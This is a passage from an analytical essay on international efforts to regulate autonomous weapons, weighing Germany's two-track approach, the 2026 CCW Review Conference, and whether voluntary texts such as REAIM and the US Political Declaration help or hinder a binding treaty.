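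Several of these points were central to the regulations that Germany proposed in 2022. Requiring predictability would have kept erratic weapons off the battlefield, and requiring human approval for changes to a mission would have stopped a munition from changing the limits of its own mission. Part of the predictability requirement remains, because the chair said that people must be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. But the regulatory half of the two-tier approach, on which Germany's reply to its critics depends, ended up weaker than Germany had proposed.

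Germany was nevertheless pleased. Its delegate said that it too had wanted additional elements, but "after a few nights rest" the text looked like an excellent result given how many ways the process could have failed. Human Rights Watch was less enthusiastic. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), it said the report did not reflect all the progress that states had made, but it still considered the text a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

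### The Review Conference of November 2026

In its report, the expert group left the next step to the Review Conference. It recommended that member states endorse the elements, without prejudice to future discussions, and decide by consensus how to continue.

Germany, Belgium, France and Singapore had circulated a paper on the options. These ranged from continuing the existing talks, which Brazil called unacceptable, to using Article 8 of the convention, which covers amendments and new protocols. Austria, Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa asked for a mandate to negotiate. Germany was more cautious at the preparatory meeting. Its delegate looked forward to discussing the next mandate and to deepening work on "a meaningful instrument", but mentioned neither negotiations nor a binding text. France said it could support negotiations and would also accept something else if consensus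 required it.

On the other side, Russia saw no convincing case for new prohibitions or restrictions and wanted each state to decide for itself how to exercise control. Turkey had already stated for the record that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. The United States praised the report and asked for a multi-year mandate, with more meeting time each year, to clarify how existing law applies.

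The conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Germany, France and Britain backed negotiations but did not want to decide in advance whether the result would be legally binding. Peru sought a binding protocol. The United States proposed a five-year path to a non-binding text.

The parties settled on a two-year mandate, with further meetings in 2027. taz's *Regeln für Killerroboter* (2026), a dpa news agency report, calls the result a minimal consensus. The delegates could not agree on a concrete mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban on especially dangerous weapons.

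Germany's position in November makes sense as a tactic. Russia, Turkey and probably the United States would have opposed a demand for a treaty, whereas talks with an open outcome might keep all states involved. The position also follows from the government's argument that rules are only worth having if they include the major military powers. But leaving the legal status open means that the "effective prohibition" Germany has promised to work for could end up as another political commitment. That would weaken the case for two tracks, because the CCW is supposed to supply the binding rules that the voluntary texts cannot. Neither the REAIM documents nor the Political Declaration prohibits any type of weapon.

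## Whether voluntary commitments help or hinder binding rules

### The case for binding law

Supporters of a treaty want rules that bind governments even after they lose interest in them. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, argued for a treaty in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), shortly before the Geneva talks resumed in August 2026. It said that autonomous weapons have reached the battlefield, for example in Ukraine, that 130 countries support a legally binding instrument, and that the expert group has a text that negotiators could start from. The coalition therefore sees no use in another round of discussion. It wants governments to settle their remaining differences in negotiations, and thinks one year is enough.

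The campaign also has a way around the consensus rule. Under Article 8 of the CCW, a state or group of states can send the UN Secretary-General a written proposal for a protocol. The Secretary-General asks all the parties for their views, and if a majority (65 or more) agree, a negotiating conference follows, which states outside the convention may also attend. Seventy parties had backed negotiations by September, which would in principle be enough. But a government that supports talks by consensus may not support a conference that Russia and the United States would probably not attend. Germany's main argument for the CCW is that those states take part.

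Some of the case for binding rules is moral. Rohrbach (2026), in *Maschine am Abzug*, a guest article for the German news site netzpolitik.org, argues that leaving the decision about a person's life to a machine violates human dignity. Testing cannot resolve that objection, which is why many campaigners want to ban weapons that target people, however accurate they are.

Rohrbach also doubts that people keep control in practice when they have to work at a machine's speed. She cites reports that Israeli soldiers spent only 20 seconds checking each person the AI system Lavender generated as a target in Gaza, and regularly checked only whether the person was male. This is a strong argument against nominal human approval but a weaker one for a treaty on autonomous weapons, because Lavender proposes targets and does not attack them. The REAIM texts and the Political Declaration cover such software,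 though Israel endorsed neither the Seoul text nor the Declaration.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of armed conflict, also wants a treaty. Its president and the UN Secretary-General appealed jointly to governments on 25 August 2026, and according to Automated Decision Research they called the expert group's work "an ideal basis" for negotiations. *Autonomous weapons* (2026), an ICRC statement from the week of the Review Conference in November, urged governments to act at once so that people keep meaningful control when weapons are used.

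In its August paper, the campaign complains about talks that never become negotiations, but it names neither REAIM nor the Political Declaration. Most criticism that names the voluntary texts comes from analysts, who think the texts are too weak. RSIS compared the A Coruña text with the report of the Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body that the Dutch government set up, and found that the text takes up only two of the commission's five core recommendations. States left out a binding agreement on human control over nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts.

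Mark Montgomery, an analyst at the Foundation for the Defense of Democracies in Washington, was dismissive of the Political Declaration in *U.S. to hold a meeting with dozens of allies*, a report by the conservative American outlet The Blaze. He welcomed the effort but called it "information sharing not policymaking" by a "hodgepodge of nations", and said the countries whose military AI should worry people most were absent. Neither RSIS nor Montgomery says the voluntary texts block a treaty.

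### The case against German restraint

The Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) members who questioned the government in 2026 think Germany worries too much about ethics and too little about countering enemy AI. In the introduction to their questions, which the Bundestag printed with the answers, they called the government's policy contradictory because it seeks to lead the world on ethical standards yet accepts that Germany must keep up with Russian and Chinese weapons. They also described a "human in the loop" paradox, in which the duty to keep a person in control conflicts with the demand for decisions at the speed of an algorithm.

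The argument is strongest for defence against large numbers of drones. If an enemy sends several hundred at once, nobody can approve each interception in time, and a force that insists on approval will lose people and equipment to one that does not. Rohrbach sees the same conflict between speed and control but concludes that governments need to limit the automation.

The AfD members asked whether Germany's weapons would become less effective against swarms of this kind. The government replied that there was no such danger, because the Bundeswehr always uses AI in accordance with the law and its rules of engagement. The reply was about legality and did not address whether the defence would work. The government could have given a better answer by citing the defence ministry's position, under which a ship's defences may fight off incoming drones by themselves once a human has released them.

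The critics' best evidence about rivals comes from China. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, reports that Georgetown University researchers analysed thousands of procurement requests issued by the Chinese military since 2022 and found that it was prototyping AI to pilot unmanned combat vehicles and to "identify and strike targets on land, at sea, and in space". Over the same period, China has expressed on-and-off support for some kind of ban. Procurement requests show what an army wants rather than what it has working, but these suggest that diplomatic support for limits has not slowed the Chinese programme much.

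There is less evidence that restraint has reduced Germany's military capability, and that evidence has little to do with the endorsed texts. The AfD members listed slow bureaucracy, data protection, poor digitalisation and the civil clauses by which some German universities rule out military research. They also mentioned the almost two decades in which governing coalitions struggled to give the Bundeswehr armed drones. All of these obstacles are domestic, and the dispute over drones began long before the first REAIM summit. The government also thinks the Bundeswehr needs AI-supported weapons, so the two sides largely agree on this point.

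Campaigners think the voluntary texts restrain too little, while defence-minded critics think German policy is too restrictive. Both could be right if Germany followed the texts conscientiously and Russia ignored the subject. The Dutch defence minister described this situation at A Coruña as a "prisoner's dilemma". But a text can put Germany at a disadvantage only if it stops the Bundeswehr from doing something useful, and Germany's interpretation of human control allows most of what the AfD members want.

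Some supporters of a treaty share the concern about defence. At the opening of the August session, Algeria spoke for the African members of the CCW, who want negotiations. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said the rules should not constrain the lawful development of technology that states need for their security.

### Do voluntary texts displace a treaty?

Voluntary commitments may hinder binding rules by letting governments tell their public that they have dealt with the problem. Austria is the clearest counterexample, because it endorsed the Political Declaration and has also been among the most persistent advocates of a treaty. Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) reported that Austria became one of the five countries leading the declaration's follow-up work in March 2024.

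In October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations on a new CCW protocol. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, reports that they proposed 25 days of talks in Geneva, over three sessions in 2027, with a draft protocol ready for that year's annual meeting. The proposal contains no prohibitions and builds on the elements that the expert group had agreed in September. The seven states seeking binding law include at least one that had endorsed the Political Declaration and one, Brazil, that had not endorsed it when The Blaze listed the absentees in 2024.

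Germany was not among the seven, but it has joined each of the broader statements in favour of negotiations. It signed the September 2025 joint statement, which called the expert group's text a "sufficient basis for negotiations of an instrument". *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, by the British campaign group Article 36, notes that 14 NATO members signed it. Germany was listed again when Brazil read out an updated version on 31 August 2026. Automated Decision Research counts 47 countries behind the final text.

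These statements commit Germany to less than they may seem to. They call for an "instrument" but do not say that it must be legally binding, whereas Sri Lanka's speech on 31 August did. They also refer to versions of the text from before the final week of bargaining, when the United States and Russia cut it back. Rohrbach lists some of the cuts, including a requirement that a person check AI-generated targets and guidance on when a software update calls for a new legal review. The text Germany endorsed as a basis for negotiations was therefore stronger than the one that reached the Review Conference.

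However, Germany's proposals of 2021 and 2022 had already left the question of legal form open before the first REAIM summit. The REAIM texts and the Declaration therefore cannot have started its reluctance to demand a treaty outright.

The totals also do not suggest that voluntary commitments are displacing support for binding rules. Automated Decision Research counted 46 states in favour of negotiating on the text at the end of 2025 and 76 by September 2026. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports that 98 states supported binding law at the mid-point of the Review Conference. Germany, France and Spain, among others, backed both the A Coruña text and the calls for negotiations, so the fall in endorsements of the REAIM texts between Seoul and A Coruña does not by itself show that governments were swapping one track for the other.

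The theory that voluntary commitments give states an excuse to avoid binding rules also fits poorly with the states that resist a treaty most strongly. Russia has never endorsed a REAIM text or the Declaration. The United States wrote the Declaration but has since turned against voluntary texts as well. When it voted against the UN's non-binding resolution on military AI in 2025, it argued, according to Just Security, that deciding the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. A government with that view does not need REAIM as an excuse to oppose a treaty. The known American and Russian objections to binding rules in Geneva are that existing law is adequate or that each state should be free to decide for itself. These objections do not rely on the REAIM texts or the Declaration.

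The evidence is better for a narrower form of displacement, inside the treaty talks. Before the Review Conference, Løvold, who favours a treaty, predicted that the United States and Russia would push for voluntary measures in place of binding law. The United States did propose a path to a non-binding text. Løvold (2026) recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that on the last night the pro-treaty majority offered "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" in the hope of winning over the two countries. Negotiators can always fall back on a voluntary text when a treaty proves too difficult, and respectable models such as the Declaration may make that compromise easier to accept, though none of the accounts of the talks shows that they did.

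REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026) does not try to take over the subject from the expert group, and mentions the group's continuing work among related developments. A push for a treaty may even hold REAIM back. Just Security expected that if the expert group failed to get a full negotiating mandate, as then happened, there would be loud calls to pursue a treaty through the UN General Assembly, which does not need consensus. States would then be unlikely to agree to a second formal process on military AI in general, and REAIM might become a lower priority.

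Diplomatic instructions would be the best evidence on whether voluntary commitments displace binding rules. If a foreign ministry's papers showed that it had dropped a demand for binding rules because it considered the Declaration or a REAIM text sufficient, they would confirm the critics' claim. Comparing states over time would also help. If states that endorsed the voluntary texts became less willing to support a treaty than similar states that did not endorse them, the texts would be a plausible cause.

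### Do they change conduct without verification?

The voluntary texts were supposed to work by getting states to share experience. The first meeting of the Declaration's endorsers, in March 2024, drew 161 people from 60 countries, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). But endorsers do not have to report what they have done. Germany told the UN in April 2025 that it was "actively engaged" in implementing the Declaration, but a government's description of its own efforts is weak evidence.

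Published policies are better evidence, but good policies among the endorsers do not show that the texts produced them, because governments find it easiest to endorse what they already do. Germany's AI rules match the Declaration in many places, but NATO and the EU probably influenced them more. The Pentagon updated its directive on autonomous weapons in January 2023, a few weeks before the United States launched the Declaration. In both countries, important parts of the policy came before the endorsement.

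After the A Coruña summit, three years after the one in The Hague, Horowitz and Kahn wrote in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, that states were deploying military AI under "a patchwork of haphazard policies", if they had any policies at all. They still support the voluntary approach. In their view, armed forces mainly want to learn how to use AI safely and effectively, and diplomats who negotiate binding rules risk losing touch with the battlefield.

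That argument is convincing for only some of the measures. An army has its own reasons to test its software and train its operators, since a munition that attacks the wrong vehicle is also a bad weapon. If another army has found a good way to test for errors in snow, a voluntary meeting is a sensible place to share it. But an army that fears losing to a faster opponent has a reason to drop any restraint that reduces its military advantage, and a shared list of good practices gives it no reason to believe that the opponent will hold back too.

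Stop Killer Robots cites reports that link American military AI in Iran to serious harm to civilians. The United States had promised in the Declaration to test its systems, train their users and build in safeguards. Outsiders cannot tell whether it neglected those measures or followed them and civilians were harmed anyway, because the Declaration does not provide access to test results or legal reviews. China's procurement of AI for attacks does not breach the Hague text it endorsed, because that text does not prohibit any weapon.

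A treaty would not fully solve the problem of verification. Two drones can look identical even if only one needs an operator's approval, and a software update may remove that requirement. A CCW protocol without inspections would often leave outsiders unable to tell the difference, but it would still affect weapons reviews in countries that take the law seriously. Lawyers who review a new German weapon under Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol must ask whether international law prohibits it. A new protocol would become part of the law they apply, whereas they have no such duty to apply the Declaration.

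Researchers could test the effect of the voluntary texts by collecting national policies, with their dates, from endorsers and from comparable states that did not endorse them, and checking whether the endorsers' rules changed more after 2023. A documented decision would be more persuasive evidence that endorsement made a difference. For example, the German defence ministry might show that it sent a loitering munition back for changes because the weapon failed the Declaration's measure on deactivation, and that no existing rule covered the fault.

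### Do they last when the sponsor changes course?

The Political Declaration has mostly failed an early test of this. The United States planned a second full meeting for 2025, according to Breaking Defense, but the process stopped after that year's change of administration. Horowitz and Kahn describe the Declaration's work on helping other countries build expertise as "previously done" and suggest that REAIM take over some of it. The working groups have therefore almost certainly stopped meeting as part of a US-led process. Almost three months after the new administration took office, Germany told the UN that it was actively engaged in the process, so either some work continued into that spring or Germany's statement was already out of date.

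The change in US policy goes beyond cancelled meetings. The AI strategy that the US Department of War published on 9 January 2026 permits "any lawful use" of AI. Under that standard, only the law limits use, so voluntary commitments that go further than the law lose their force. This gives campaigners for binding rules a good argument that if the Declaration's measures had been in a treaty ratified by the United States, a use of AI would have had to comply with them to count as "lawful".

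But a treaty might not have held either. Just Security notes that the new National Defense Strategy calls the rules-based international order a "cloud-castle" abstraction, and that President Trump has said he does not "need international law". States can also withdraw from treaties, but withdrawal is a formal, public act that a government has to defend, whereas the Declaration's process ended without anyone having to renounce it.

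The American change also weakens one of Germany's answers to the AfD. AfD members asked whether aligning technically with American or British standards might undermine German ethical criteria, such as a ban on fully autonomous attacks. The government replied that NATO's principles for responsible AI guide all the allies and keep technology in line with legal and ethical requirements. But those principles are also political commitments, and the United States, NATO's most powerful member, now has a strategy that hardly mentions responsible AI.

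REAIM has held up better, probably because it never depended on one large sponsor. The third summit went ahead although the United States did not endorse its text, and Horowitz and Kahn report that the American and Chinese delegations were both much smaller than in Seoul. They advise the middle powers to keep inviting the two countries but not to worry about how much they take part. An article in Just Security suggests REAIM could take up the practical questions that the Declaration's working groups left behind. REAIM's future is still uncertain, and RSIS noted in late February 2026 that the summit had ended with no indication of a fourth in 2027.

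National rules can outlast the international process that encouraged them. Germany put its AI concept into effect in April 2026, well over a year after the change of administration in Washington, and the American strategy does not oblige it to relax its testing requirements. Whether the Declaration itself can recover depends on the other endorsers. Austria, Bahrain, Canada and Portugal helped to lead its working groups, and Germany and Austria ran the one on oversight together. If any of them called a new meeting without the United States, or published what the groups had achieved, that would be good evidence that the commitment can survive without American sponsorship.
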